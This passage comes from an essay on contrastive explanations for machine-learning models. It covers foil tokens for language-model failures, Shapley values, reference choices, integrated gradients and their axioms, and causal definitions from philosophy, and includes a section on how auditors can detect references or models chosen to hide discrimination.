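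They first had to find the fact, which they defined as the earliest token at which the model left the path to a correct answer. Four larger language models each proposed a token, and people checked the cases in which at least two agreed. On three of the benchmarks, two or more proposals were within three tokens of each other in at least 86% of cases, but they matched exactly in only 56% to 74%.

Their procedure for choosing the foil, which they call the contrast token, has four steps:

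1. Assume that the mistaken token is the one to which the model gave the highest logit.
2. Look through the model's ten most likely tokens at that point, and take the highest-ranked one that would plausibly lead to a more correct continuation.
3. If there isn't one, do the same with the ten most likely tokens of a larger model from the same family.
4. If that fails too, have a person work out a suitable token. If several would do, take the one that the original model ranked highest.

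They also required that substituting the contrast token put the model back on a correct path, and that the mistaken token's logit exceed the contrast token's by more than 1, which makes the mistaken token at least 2.7 times as likely. These conditions excluded most of the failures.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable pairs | No contrast token found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
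| GAIA2 | long tasks using apps | 300 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | mathematics problems | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

In EvalPlus, another 43.3% of failures were excluded because nobody could identify the mistaken token. The percentages are approximate, since usable and excluded cases total 102% to 107% on the other three benchmarks. Even so, the procedure found a foil for only about one failure in five. Larger models may recover from their mistakes more often, which would make contrast tokens easier to find, but Tan and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

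For the remaining cases, they explained the logit difference with AttnLRP, a version of LRP for language models that works like gradient times input with modified slopes. In one case, the user wanted a travel itinerary with no commas, and the model put a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls", where the contrast token was "and". The word "commas" in the instructions should have counted strongly against the comma, but it did so only in a model with 4 billion parameters and not in the smallest model. Giving too little weight to a relevant word was the most common kind of failure on all four benchmarks.

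On three of the benchmarks, the scores for input tokens were enough to identify a likely reason for most of the usable failures. On MATH, many failures remained unexplained even after the researchers traced the scores through the network's layers. For example, a model had calculated 1.0175 to the power of 20 as far as "1.4" and then ranked "0" above "1" as the next digit. The fact and the foil are clear here, but the mistake was in the model's arithmetic, and no word in the prompt accounts for it.

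Tan and colleagues also hid the highest-scoring tokens in 60 failures to see whether this would change the output. With AttnLRP, hiding an average of 1.7 tokens stopped the model from choosing the mistaken token in every case. Plain gradients required hiding an average of 3.7 tokens and succeeded in 97% of cases. The researchers call this fixing the failure, but the model's new choice might also have been wrong. The test compared methods of scoring a named contrast, so it doesn't show how much the contrast itself helped.

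Fixing the pair of tokens made it possible to measure the same contrast in different models. On IFEval, the researchers took the smallest model's mistaken tokens and their alternatives and compared the same pairs in larger models, where the logit difference usually moved towards the better token. The difference also fell steadily over the training of another model, Olmo-3-7B-Think. Without a foil, these comparisons would be harder to interpret, because a token's logit can rise or fall along with all the others.

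People didn't always reach the same diagnosis from identical questions and scores. Two annotators initially agreed on the type of failure in only 39% of the IFEval cases and 58% of the EvalPlus cases. After discussing their definitions, they agreed on 83% of a later set of EvalPlus cases.

### Swapping one plausible foil for another

A mistaken token often has several reasonable alternatives. The itinerary could have continued with "and", "where" or a new line instead of a comma. Tan and colleagues tried three other contrast tokens for each of 12 of their failure cases. On average, 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the mistake stayed the same. Two lists of ten words drawn at random from a 54-word prompt, the average length in IFEval, would share about two.

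However, the test covers only part of what a reader would use. It counts the tokens that favoured the mistake, but the most common diagnosis, that a relevant word was given too little weight, depends on the tokens that counted against the mistake, such as "commas". Twelve cases is also a small sample, and all had passed the strict test for a contrast token, so they are probably among the clearest failures.

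Yin and Neubig have broader evidence about which foils are interchangeable. They chose common words as facts and used the 10,000 most frequent tokens as foils for each, then grouped the foils by the explanations they produced in GPT-2. When the fact was "he", one group consisted of female pronouns such as "she", "her" and "herself". When the fact was "black", one group contained mainly colours and another contained nationalities and regions, such as "Asian", "English" and "European". So the explanation for why GPT-2 wrote "black" rather than "white" is much the same as for "black" rather than "red", but the explanation for "black" rather than "Asian" is likely to be different. These groups reflect averages over 500 sentences, so the explanations for two colours could still differ in a particular sentence.

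The subtraction rule predicts this, because two colours depend on the context in similar ways, so their own scores are similar and swapping them changes little. In the "barking" example, "crying" and "walking" were both plausible foils but gave different explanations, so plausibility alone doesn't make two foils interchangeable.

Someone who doesn't know which token to name as the foil may be able to describe a kind of alternative instead, such as "some other colour" or "any way of continuing without a comma". Northcott's requirement of uniformity suggests a way to check whether the description is precise enough. If every token of that kind gives roughly the same scores, the question has a clear answer and any of them can serve as the foil. If not, the person asking has to say more about what they expected the model to write.

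## Fixing the input alternative

The actual bird in the toy classifier has large wings and no white patch. Someone who asks "why crow rather than magpie?" about this bird still has to choose another bird to compare it with.

The crow logit minus the magpie logit is 1 − 4P, and the crow logit minus the emu logit is −1 + 5W − 2P. Both differences are weighted sums, so each feature's score is its weight times the change in its value from the reference input to the actual input. Any of the three other possible birds can be the reference.

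| Reference bird | Crow over magpie: W | Crow over magpie: P | Crow over emu: W | Crow over emu: P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small wings, no patch | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| large wings, patch | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| small wings, patch | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The top row uses the all-zero reference, which gives the patch a score of 0. If the reference is a bird with large wings and a patch, which the classifier labels "magpie", the lack of a patch scores 4 against magpie. Two people using these references would report different scores for the same network, bird and foil, and both would have calculated correctly.

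With that reference, the lack of a patch also scores 2 against emu, although adding a patch would have shrunk crow's lead over emu without reversing it. The large wings score zero because the reference has them too. This understates their importance, since small wings would have produced "emu".

### How Shapley values divide a difference

These scores are easy to calculate because the bird's features don't interact. When features do interact, the effect of changing one depends on which others have already changed. Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, introduce them with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. One can calculate an employee's share in three steps:

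1. Imagine the employees arriving one at a time, in some order.
2. Record how much the profit rises when this employee arrives.
3. Repeat this for every possible order and take the average.

If D is the set of all employees and v(S) is the profit when only the group S works, employee i's share is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

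The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the group S arrives before i. To explain a model, we replace employees with features and profit with the model's output. Most models can't run with a feature missing, so we have to define v(S). The simplest choice is the model's output for a hybrid input, which takes the features in S from the actual input and the rest from the reference.

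*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) uses a made-up program that scores applicants for a job as a mover. It gives 1 to men who lift well and 0 to everyone else. Suppose the applicant is a man who lifts well and the reference is a woman who doesn't. If we change the woman's sex first, the output stays at 0. Changing her lifting ability then raises it to 1, so lifting gets all the credit. In the other order, sex gets all the credit. Shapley values average over the two orders, so each feature gets 0.5. If the reference is instead a man who lifts badly, sex gets 0 and lifting gets 1.

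Once v is fixed, Shapley values are the only scores that meet a short list of conditions, such as equal credit for features that always contribute equally. This is a large part of their appeal. But the conditions don't determine v, and Merrick and Taly found that several methods, all said to have this uniqueness, give different scores for the same input even when computed exactly.

The best-known of these methods is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) traces most of the difficulty of approximating SHAP scores to two choices: how many combinations of features to evaluate, and which values to substitute for missing features. With 30 features there are about a billion combinations, so software usually evaluates a sample. More computing time improves the sample but doesn't help with choosing the substitute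 values.

### Averaging over a reference distribution

Many methods use a distribution of references instead of a single one. They substitute values from many inputs and average the results. Merrick and Taly prove that the final score is the average of the Shapley values computed separately for each reference.

In their hiring example, 50% of the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who lift badly, and 10% are women who lift badly. The scores for a man who lifts well depend on how a method draws its references.

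| Reference distribution | Method | Score for sex | Score for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| the actual applicants | KernelSHAP | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| each feature drawn separately from the applicants | QII | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| all four combinations, equally often | IME | 0.375 | 0.375 |

When the applicant is compared with the women, sex and lifting score 0.5 each. When he is compared with the men who lift badly, lifting scores 1 and sex 0, and when he is compared with the other men who lift well, both score 0. Weighting these comparisons by 10%, 40% and 50% gives the scores in the top row, 0.05 for sex and 0.45 for lifting. The program treats its two features the same way, so the gap between the scores comes entirely from the mix of applicants.

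Merrick and Taly conclude that the methods disagree because they answer different contrastive questions, and that whoever wants the explanation should choose the references deliberately. Someone who asks why grading software gave an essay a B+ should compare it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with every essay in the class.

One test used a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. The model gave a high-income applicant a risk score of 0.28, which was too high for a lender that accepts only the safest 15% of applications. When the references were all applicants, income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each scored 0.00. When the references were only the accepted applicants, they scored 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the highest score both times (0.10 and 0.11).

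We can get from a foil to a set of references by using inputs for which the foil was the output. In the bird classifier, the only bird that gets "magpie" outright has large wings and a patch, and a bird with small wings and a patch produces a tie between magpie and emu. Both references give 0 for wings and 4 for the lack of a patch, so for the foil "magpie" it doesn't matter which one we use. For the foil "emu" it matters a little, because the reference without a patch gives the patch a score of 0, and the tied bird gives it 2. Naming a foil can therefore narrow down the references a lot, but it helps less when the inputs behind that foil are more varied. Accepted loan applicants, for example, are probably much more varied than the magpies in this four-bird example.

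### Scores that change sign

Averaging can also hide where the separate comparisons agree and where they conflict. Merrick and Taly explained why a model gave a well-educated person a very low probability of earning more than $50,000 a year. Education had an average score of −0.01, which suggests that it hardly mattered. They then grouped the references by the scores each one produced.

| Share of references | Average output for them | Score for education | Score for marital status |
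|---|---|---|---|
| 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| 28.0% | 0.31 | 0.08 | −0.21 |
| 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.15 | −0.28 |
| 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.47 | −0.14 |

Education raised this person's output relative to more than a quarter of the references and lowered it sharply relative to a few others, though the person, the model and the output being explained are the same in every row. Whether education counted for or against a high income therefore depends on whom the person is compared with, much as whether Schaffer's train switch caused the arrival depends on the switch's other setting. Marital status, by contrast, counted against a high income in every group.

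In another of their examples, a model predicted that people would rent 210 bicycles, and the hour of the day had an average score of only 3. But the hour had the largest score of any feature, ignoring signs, relative to more than 60% of the individual references.

Some disagreement comes from measurement error. With a random sample of 100 references, the hour's average score was −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. Two people who had agreed on the reference distribution could therefore report opposite signs because they drew different samples. Using more references reduces this error, but it would not remove the differences between the groups in the table.

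### "Why this output rather than the average?"

SHAP's scores add up to the difference between the actual output, f(x), and the average output, E(f(x)). In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) therefore read the scores as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" They object that the average is an odd output to expect, since there may be no input that produces it. In the hiring example, half the applicants get 1 and half get 0, so the average is 0.5, which the program never outputs.

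The objection is less serious if the scores are an average of separate comparisons. Each comparison then explains why the output is f(x) rather than f(r) for a reference r, which can be a real applicant. Kumar and colleagues accept that the scores can be read this way when a method substitutes values while ignoring how features are related. Their remaining objection is that people usually have particular contrasts in mind, and an average of many contrasts may not explain any of them. In the hiring example, lifting gets a score of 0.45, but its score in the individual comparisons is 0.5, 1 or 0.

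They also warn against treating a score as advice. Suppose a model's output is 2 − (x − 1)², and x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the population. Then the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so x has a score of 2. That person might infer from the positive score that a higher x would be better, but the output is highest at x = 1.

Choosing a more desirable reference doesn't fully solve this, because a Shapley value averages the effect of changing one feature alone with other differences. For example, relative to a woman who lifts badly, a successful male applicant's sex has a score of 0.5, even though changing only his sex would lower the output from 1 to 0.

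### Choosing a reference by its question

The common choices of reference answer different questions, and each has its own weakness.

| Reference | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| all zeros | Why this output rather than the output for an input of zeros? | zero can be an arbitrary value |
| the average of each feature | Why this output rather than the output for average values? | the average may describe no possible case |
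| the training data | How does this case differ from cases in general? | opposite effects can cancel |
| a neutral point | What moved the output away from the decision threshold? | many points lie on the threshold |
| the nearest inputs with another output | What separates this case from similar ones that turned out differently? | "nearest" depends on a measure of distance |

Chen and colleagues use a model that takes a person's height, weight and gender to show how arbitrary a reference of zero can be. If the programmer codes men as 0, being male gets a score of 0. If she codes men as 1 and adjusts the model to match, its outputs don't change but the score becomes −10. The reference is a man under the first coding and a woman under the second, so the contrast changes without anyone saying so. Under both codings, the reference also has zero height and weight. Using averages as the reference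 gives the same score under both codings, but the reference is then half female and half male.

Drawing references from the training data avoids such inputs, and one can restrict the data to suit the question. Chen and colleagues mention explaining an older man's risk of death relative to other older men. Age and sex would then contribute little, because the references share them, and the scores would mainly reflect what is unusual about him within that group. Drawing every value from a uniform distribution is riskier. In the income example, that method gave capital gains a score of −0.79 and every other feature very little. The person had no capital gains, and neither did over 90% of people in the data, but a value drawn uniformly is almost never exactly zero.

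Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, propose a neutral reference, an input that puts the model exactly on the threshold at which a decision-maker would change her choice. In the bird classifier, crow and magpie tie when P = 0.25. Relative to that point, the lack of a patch scores 1, which is crow's entire lead. But no real bird corresponds to P = 0.25, because a patch is either present or absent. The paper's proof that a neutral reference exists assumes continuous features and a single-layer network.

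Many inputs usually produce an output equal to the threshold, so Izzo and colleagues add a rule for choosing among them. Every feature that raises the output must be at the same percentile of its own distribution, and every feature that lowers it must be at the opposite percentile. For example, if the first group is at the 70th percentile, the second must be at the 30th. A program can then raise the first group's percentile until the output reaches the threshold. For networks with several layers, they apply this procedure to each unit separately, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

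They tested the neutral reference against zeros, averages, the data distribution and the most distant example in the data. They used each one to select the most important features, replaced those features with average values, retrained the network and measured how much worse it performed. The data distribution gave the best selection on 100 artificial datasets, and the neutral reference gave the best on data about credit card defaults, though the credit card test used a sample of only about 300 clients. In another test, only the neutral reference always brought the logit steadily to zero as features were removed. This result is less impressive because a logit of zero is what "neutral" means for a threshold of 0.5.

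In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) want explanations that help people reverse a decision. They compare a rejected loan applicant with the 100 most similar people in the training data whom the model would accept. They think an applicant is likely to ask why the model rejected her "when compared to similar users that were accepted". In one of their artificial cases, a feature counts in an applicant's favour when she is compared with the whole training set, but against her when she is compared with similar people who were accepted.

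An applicant can't tell from a score whether to raise or lower a feature, so Albini and colleagues added an arrow pointing from the applicant's value towards the average among the 100 references. They simulated applicants who changed only their most important features, in the suggested directions, until the model accepted them. On three datasets, applicants who followed the new explanations were accepted after smaller changes more often than those who followed explanations based on the training set, or on everyone with the opposite label or prediction.

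The comparison wasn't quite even, however, because the new method took its arrows from each applicant's own neighbours, while the other methods had to use overall correlations between features and outcomes. Some of the advantage may come from better arrows rather than better references. The models were collections of decision trees, and no real people took part. Somebody also has to decide what makes two applicants similar, so Baron's worry that a bank could pick a measure of distance to suit itself still applies.

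### Inputs that could not exist

Even if both the input and the reference are real, the hybrids between them may not be. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with three features, where the third is always the product of the other two. If the input is (2, 3, 6) and the reference is (1, 1, 1), one of the hybrids is (2, 3, 1), which breaks the rule. Training included no examples like it, so the model's output for it may be close to arbitrary, but that output still affects the scores. Similarly, a hybrid of a crow photograph and a black image might show half the crow beside a black rectangle.

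Conditional scores avoid such inputs because they fill in missing features only from cases that match the features present. Interventional scores, which Chen and colleagues call marginal, don't require this match.

Merrick and Taly use a second hiring program, which accepts every man and rejects every woman, to show how badly conditional scores can mislead. The program ignores lifting, but for a man who lifts well, the conditional scores for sex and lifting are both 0.05. All the good lifters among the applicants are men, so learning that an applicant lifts well raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1, just as learning that he is male does. These scores would mislead anyone checking the program for sex discrimination. Chen and colleagues describe a similar result from a model that predicts deaths. The model didn't use body mass index, but conditional scores made the index look important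 because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure.

Other researchers see this as an advantage. Kumar and colleagues give the example of redlining, in which a lender discriminates through a proxy such as an applicant's neighbourhood. If a model doesn't use race as a feature, race's marginal score will be zero, but its conditional score can show that the model's outputs closely track race.

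Conditional scores also depend on which features one lists. Suppose that knowing feature A or B alone doesn't change the expected output, but knowing both raises it by 1. Each then gets a score of 1/2. If the list also includes C, an exact copy of B, then by the formulas that Kumar and colleagues derive, A's score rises to 2/3, while B and C get 1/6 each. B and C together now get less than B got alone, although the outputs for realistic inputs haven't changed.

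Estimating the scores is hard too, because few cases match on several features at once. A dataset may include only one person who is exactly 5.879 feet tall. Researchers can accept near matches or train a second model to fill the gaps, but then the explanation depends partly on how they define similarity or on the second model.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional scores a catch-22. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal scores for finding out which features a model uses and conditional scores for finding out what information its outputs carry. Their view seems right for questions of the form "why this output rather than that one, given this input rather than that one?", because only marginal scores can be used to answer them. Conditional scores have no fixed set of alternative inputs, since the references change as features are filled in. Merrick and Taly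 therefore could not express conditional scores as an average over one reference distribution.

The strange hybrids are still a problem. An applicant who wants to know why the bank rejected her has little use for facts about people who couldn't exist, even though the network has an output for (2, 3, 1) and a claim about that output can be true. References close to her own case are safer for her because they produce less extreme hybrids.

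### A masked prompt as the reference

*DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for language models that has an explicit reference but no foil. The method takes a prompt and a response that the model has already written, and computes the response's log-probability first with the original prompt and then with the words to be explained replaced by end-of-sequence tokens, which normally mark where a text stops. The rest of the prompt and the response stay the same. The method then divides the difference between the two log-probabilities among the replaced words.

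To do this, it works backwards through the network and compares the two runs at each step. If an operation's input changed from a₀ to a₁ and its output from h₀ to h₁, the method uses

$$\frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

in place of the slope at a₁. The two can be very different. Sundararajan and colleagues' example function rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so its slope at x = 2 is zero, but relative to x = 0 this ratio is 0.5. Multiplying 0.5 by the distance of 2 recovers the full rise of 1. Where the network multiplies two quantities that have both changed, the method splits their joint effect equally, as Shapley values would. The word scores therefore add up to the measured difference, and a reader can sum them over a sentence or a passage.

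Liang and colleagues tested their method on 1,243 examples of retrieval and reasoning with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. They masked the highest-scoring words in stages and measured how quickly the response became less probable. Their method ranked words better than the six others tested on 10 of 13 tasks. On tasks that involved finding facts hidden among distractions, it recovered 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant text than FlashTrace, a recent competing method. However, the masking test used the same end-of-sequence tokens as the method's reference, so it mainly shows that the scores are good for that comparison. A different comparison, such as replacing one name with another, could give a different ranking.

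One of their examples is a passage that mentions both the playwright William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton. A high score for a word means that the response was more probable with the word than with the mask. It doesn't show why the model gave that response rather than one about the other man, since a word could make both responses more probable. Somebody could add the second response as a foil by writing it out, running the method on both responses and subtracting one set of scores from the other. The reference would stay the same.

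### References chosen to hide a feature

A company that has to explain its decisions may also get to choose the references, and could use them to hide what its program does. For the program that accepts every man and rejects every woman, an accepted man's sex has a score of 1 relative to a woman. The score is only 0.10 relative to the actual applicants, because nine in ten of them are men, and 0 relative to other men. A report that used only male references would therefore make the program appear to ignore sex, even though its decisions depend on nothing else.

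An outsider would easily notice if the company left out all the women, but might not notice a smaller change. The score for sex equals the share of women among the references, so with 100 references, picking a set with 5 women instead of 10 halves the score. A fair random sample would contain 5 or fewer women about 6% of the time, so an outsider would have little reason to suspect anything. The company could get such a set by drawing random samples until one gave a low enough score.

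An auditor can prevent this by drawing the references herself, or by using all the applicants so that there is no sample to choose. She should also look at the comparisons separately. In this example, every comparison with a woman gives sex a score of 1, but the average is only 0.05 or 0.10. These steps still leave open which population to use. All applicants, accepted applicants and similar applicants are each a reasonable choice for some question, so a company could pick the most flattering one without falsifying anything. A report of the scores should therefore name the population.

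Controlling the references doesn't help against a company that alters the program itself. Kumar and colleagues report that Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic hybrids that KernelSHAP relies on, so the scores made the models look fair. Such a model still discriminates in its actual decisions, so an auditor is more likely to catch it if she examines its outputs for real applicants as well as the scores.

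## What still varies when both alternatives are fixed

Two people who agree on the network, the input, the foil and a single input reference can still get different scores. When features interact, as they do in most networks, two methods can divide the difference between the two outputs among the features in different ways without either being wrong. The bird classifier's features don't interact, so both people would get the same scores for it.

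### An alarm with two sensors

A smoke alarm has two sensors, x₁ and x₂, each with the value 1 if it detects smoke and 0 if it doesn't. The alarm sounds if either sensor detects smoke, so its function is x₁ OR x₂. One day both sensors detect smoke and the alarm sounds. The foil is silence, and the reference is (0, 0), in which neither sensor detects anything. There are at least three ways to score the first sensor:

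- Start from the actual input and switch the first sensor to 0. The alarm still sounds because of the second sensor, so the first one scores 0.
- Start from the reference and switch the first sensor to 1. The alarm goes from silent to sounding, so the sensor scores 1.
- Use Shapley values, which average over the two orders in which the sensors can change. The first sensor gets 1 if it changes first and 0 if it changes second, so it scores 1/2.

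The second sensor gets the same scores as the first. The table also includes an alarm that sounds only if both sensors detect smoke.

| Rule | Either sensor is enough (OR) | Both are necessary (AND) |
|---|---|---|
| remove one from the input | 0 each | 1 each |
| add one to the reference | 1 each | 0 each |
| Shapley values | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

Only the Shapley values add up to 1, the difference between an alarm's output when it sounds and when it is silent. But they are the same for both alarms, so they don't show whether one sensor would have been enough. An engineer who wants to know if she can safely disconnect a sensor needs the top row.

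By Schaffer's test, having (1, 1) rather than (0, 0) caused the alarm to sound rather than stay silent. But to divide the credit between the sensors, a method has to consider at least one hybrid input, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and neither is a stated alternative. Removing the first sensor's signal compares (1, 1) with (0, 1), where the second sensor has detected smoke, and adding it to the reference compares (1, 0) with (0, 0), where the second sensor hasn't. The scores of 0 and 1 therefore don't conflict, because they measure the first sensor's contribution under different conditions.

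With n yes-or-no features, there are $2^{n-1}$ such questions about each feature, one for every combination of the others. A Shapley value is a weighted average of the answers.

### Gradual changes and sudden ones

Shapley values and integrated gradients both satisfy completeness, but they can still give different attributions. For example, the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2^2$ is 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the reference (0, 0). It is also 0 at both hybrids, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so whichever feature changes last gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 1/2.

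Integrated gradients changes both features together, along the straight line from the reference to the input. If α is the fraction of the distance covered, the score for feature i is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

The slopes of this function are $x_2^2$ for the first feature and $2x_1x_2$ for the second. At each point on the line both features equal α, so the slopes are α² and 2α², and the scores are

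$$\text{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \text{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The second feature gets more credit because the output is twice as sensitive to it at every point on the line. Shapley values don't reflect this difference because they use only inputs in which each feature is 0 or 1, and squaring leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. They would be the same for x₁x₂.

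Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, explain how the two methods are related. Suppose we divide each feature's change into equal steps, treat every step as a separate feature, and compute Shapley values for the steps. As the number of steps grows, the totals for the original features approach their integrated gradients, provided the function is smooth. In the example, using two steps per feature lowers the first feature's share from 1/2 to 5/12, and the share approaches 1/3 as more steps are added.

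One method thus changes each feature all at once, while the other changes all the features gradually and together. Only a sudden change makes sense for a white patch that is either present or absent, but both kinds make sense for the brightness of a pixel. If the reference is a black image, gradual change produces dimmer versions of the photograph, while sudden changes produce images that mix black pixels with original ones. Sundararajan and Najmi consider these mixtures less realistic.

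### Choosing a rule by its axioms

One reply is that a good rule should satisfy certain axioms, and that the right axioms leave only one rule. Sundararajan and Najmi prove a result of this kind for Baseline Shapley, their name for Shapley values with a single reference, as in the alarm and product examples. Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients share four of the axioms:

- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the weighted sums of their scores.
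- Dummy: a feature that the function ignores scores zero.
- Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's units or zero point, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change its score.
- Symmetry: two features get the same score if the function treats them alike and they have equal values in both the input and the reference.

Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients satisfy the same four axioms, but a different fifth axiom distinguishes each. Subject to some technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies the four and demand monotonicity, which requires that if a function never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature's value never lowers its score. Integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies the four and proportionality, which requires scores in proportion to the features' values when the function depends only on their sum and the reference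 is zero.

Two of their functions show what each axiom excludes. One returns the smaller of x₁ and x₂. The reference is all zeros, and x₂ is held at 1. When x₁ is 0.5, it limits the output, and integrated gradients gives it the full credit of 0.5. When x₁ rises to 5, x₂ becomes the limit and the score for x₁ falls to 0, which violates demand monotonicity. For the same change, baseline Shapley raises the score for x₁ from 0.25 to 0.5.

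The other function is (x₁ + x₂)³, where x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1. Integrated gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, the same 5:1 ratio as the features. Baseline Shapley divides it into 170 and 46, which violates proportionality.

The proof converts attribution into a problem economists had already studied, in which several people share the cost of a service. Affine scale invariance allows shifting and flipping the features until the reference is all zeros and no feature is negative. Linearity allows writing any function with bounded slopes as the difference between two functions that never decrease. Each of these two functions is a cost-sharing problem, for which economists had shown that only one rule satisfies the axioms.

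Unlike earlier uniqueness results for Shapley values, this one covers how the method fills in missing features. But someone still has to choose demand monotonicity over proportionality, and the network, the foil and the reference don't determine that choice. Both conditions are reasonable, and Sundararajan and Najmi don't think it is obvious which method better handles a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. Sarpong and Commey similarly think that, for attribution in general, asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

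### Splitting one feature into two

The scores also depend on what counts as a feature. In the alarm that needs both sensors, each sensor has a Shapley value of 1/2. Suppose an engineer instead describes the second sensor as two features, a battery and a detector, both of which have to work. The three necessary features have equal roles, so each gets 1/3, and the second sensor's total rises to 2/3 although the alarm hasn't changed. If she split the second sensor into nine necessary parts, its total would be 9/10.

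Changing the rule doesn't necessarily avoid this. If we write the alarm's function as a product, integrated gradients also gives each feature 1/2 when there are two features and 1/3 when there are three.

The same thing can happen with language models, which may represent one word as a single token and another as three. If removing any of the four tokens eliminates the whole effect, each token gets 1/4 of the attribution, so the longer word gets 3/4 in total. With words as the features, each word would get 1/2.

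Choosing the features can have the same effect as choosing the rule. In the cubed function above, suppose x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of crates in two shipments. If each shipment is a feature, Baseline Shapley gives the shipment of five crates 170. If each crate is a feature, all six crates are interchangeable and get 36 each, so the same shipment gets 180, the same score it got from integrated gradients.

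The results of some methods also depend on how a network arranges its calculation. Deep SHAP, for example, applies Shapley values one layer at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the product x₁x₂x₃, where every feature is 1 in the input and 0 in the reference.

| How the network computes the product | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| multiplies x₁ and x₂ first | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| multiplies x₂ and x₃ first | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
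| Baseline Shapley on the whole function | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Sundararajan and Najmi count the upper two rows as a defect, since both networks give the same output for every input. They are right if the question is about the function. Someone asking how a particular network computes it might want the order to matter, but would have to say so.

### Relativity to a model

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about causation. Halpern and Pearl define causation relative to a structural causal model, with its variables and equations. Peter Menzies, Christopher Hitchcock and Ned Hall have proposed that causal claims are relative to defaults, meaning the outcomes that count as normal for the system. Schaffer replies that contrasts are enough for ordinary cases such as the forest fire and the train switch.

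Schaffer would also accept a version of his view in which every event considered has its own alternatives, not just the cause and the effect. An input reference does something similar for a network by giving each feature an alternative value. The alarm example therefore fixes more than Schaffer's simple test requires.

Schaffer thinks that once speakers have fixed a model's variables and their possible values, there is a right answer about which equations connect them. This is plainly true for a network, since anyone can run it and check. He also finds it natural to think that there is an objective fact about which events exist, and that leaving some of them out of a model is risky.

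That claim is plausible for networks, but it doesn't settle which features to use. A classifier takes in a definite list of numbers, often three per pixel for red, green and blue. One can treat each number, each pixel or each patch of similar pixels as a feature, and all of these exist. Tokens are equally definite for a given language model, but so are the words they make up. If whole words and their tokens both exist, a complete inventory has to include both, but dividing credit between them would count the same text twice, so one has to choose.

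Features that researchers extract from inside a network, such as Visser and colleagues' visual concepts, are even less definite. The network's activations are definite, but a procedure set to extract more concepts might divide "beak" into its shape and its colour. That split could change the scores even if both sets of concepts described the activations equally well.

However, splitting a feature can change the shares of credit without changing any yes-or-no verdict about what is a cause. If both sensors are necessary, the alarm would have stayed silent if the battery, the detector or the whole second sensor had failed, so each passes Schaffer's test however many parts are listed. This affects how much the examples count against Schaffer, because he was defending a claim about what causes what, not about how much credit each cause deserves.

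### Halpern and Pearl on the alarm

When either sensor is enough to set off the alarm, even whether a sensor counts as a cause depends on the definition of a cause. Halpern's 2015 definition, which Strobel and colleagues used for the bank's risk score, lets us hold other features only at their actual values. Switching off only the first sensor then doesn't silence the alarm, because the second still detects smoke, but switching off both does. The two sensors together are therefore a cause, and each is only part of it.

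Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition instead counts each sensor as a cause by itself. With some restrictions, it also lets us hold other variables at values they didn't actually have. If we hold the second sensor at 0, the first determines whether the alarm sounds, and vice versa.

The two definitions correspond closely to the two simple scoring rules. Under the 2015 definition, testing whether the first sensor alone is a cause means comparing (1, 1) with (0, 1), as removal does. The 2005 definition also permits comparing (1, 0) with (0, 0), as adding to the reference does. For the alarm that needs both sensors, both definitions count each sensor as a cause by itself. Whether a sensor counts as a cause depends on the definition, the function and the values of the variables, not on who is asking.

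### Relativity to defaults

The best case for defaults is an example with the same OR function as the alarm. Suppose nobody poisons a man's drink, but his bodyguard puts an antidote in it, and the man survives. He would survive if there were no poison or if there were an antidote, and both conditions hold. Most people would presumably say that each sensor helped set off the alarm, but would hesitate to say that the antidote helped the man survive.

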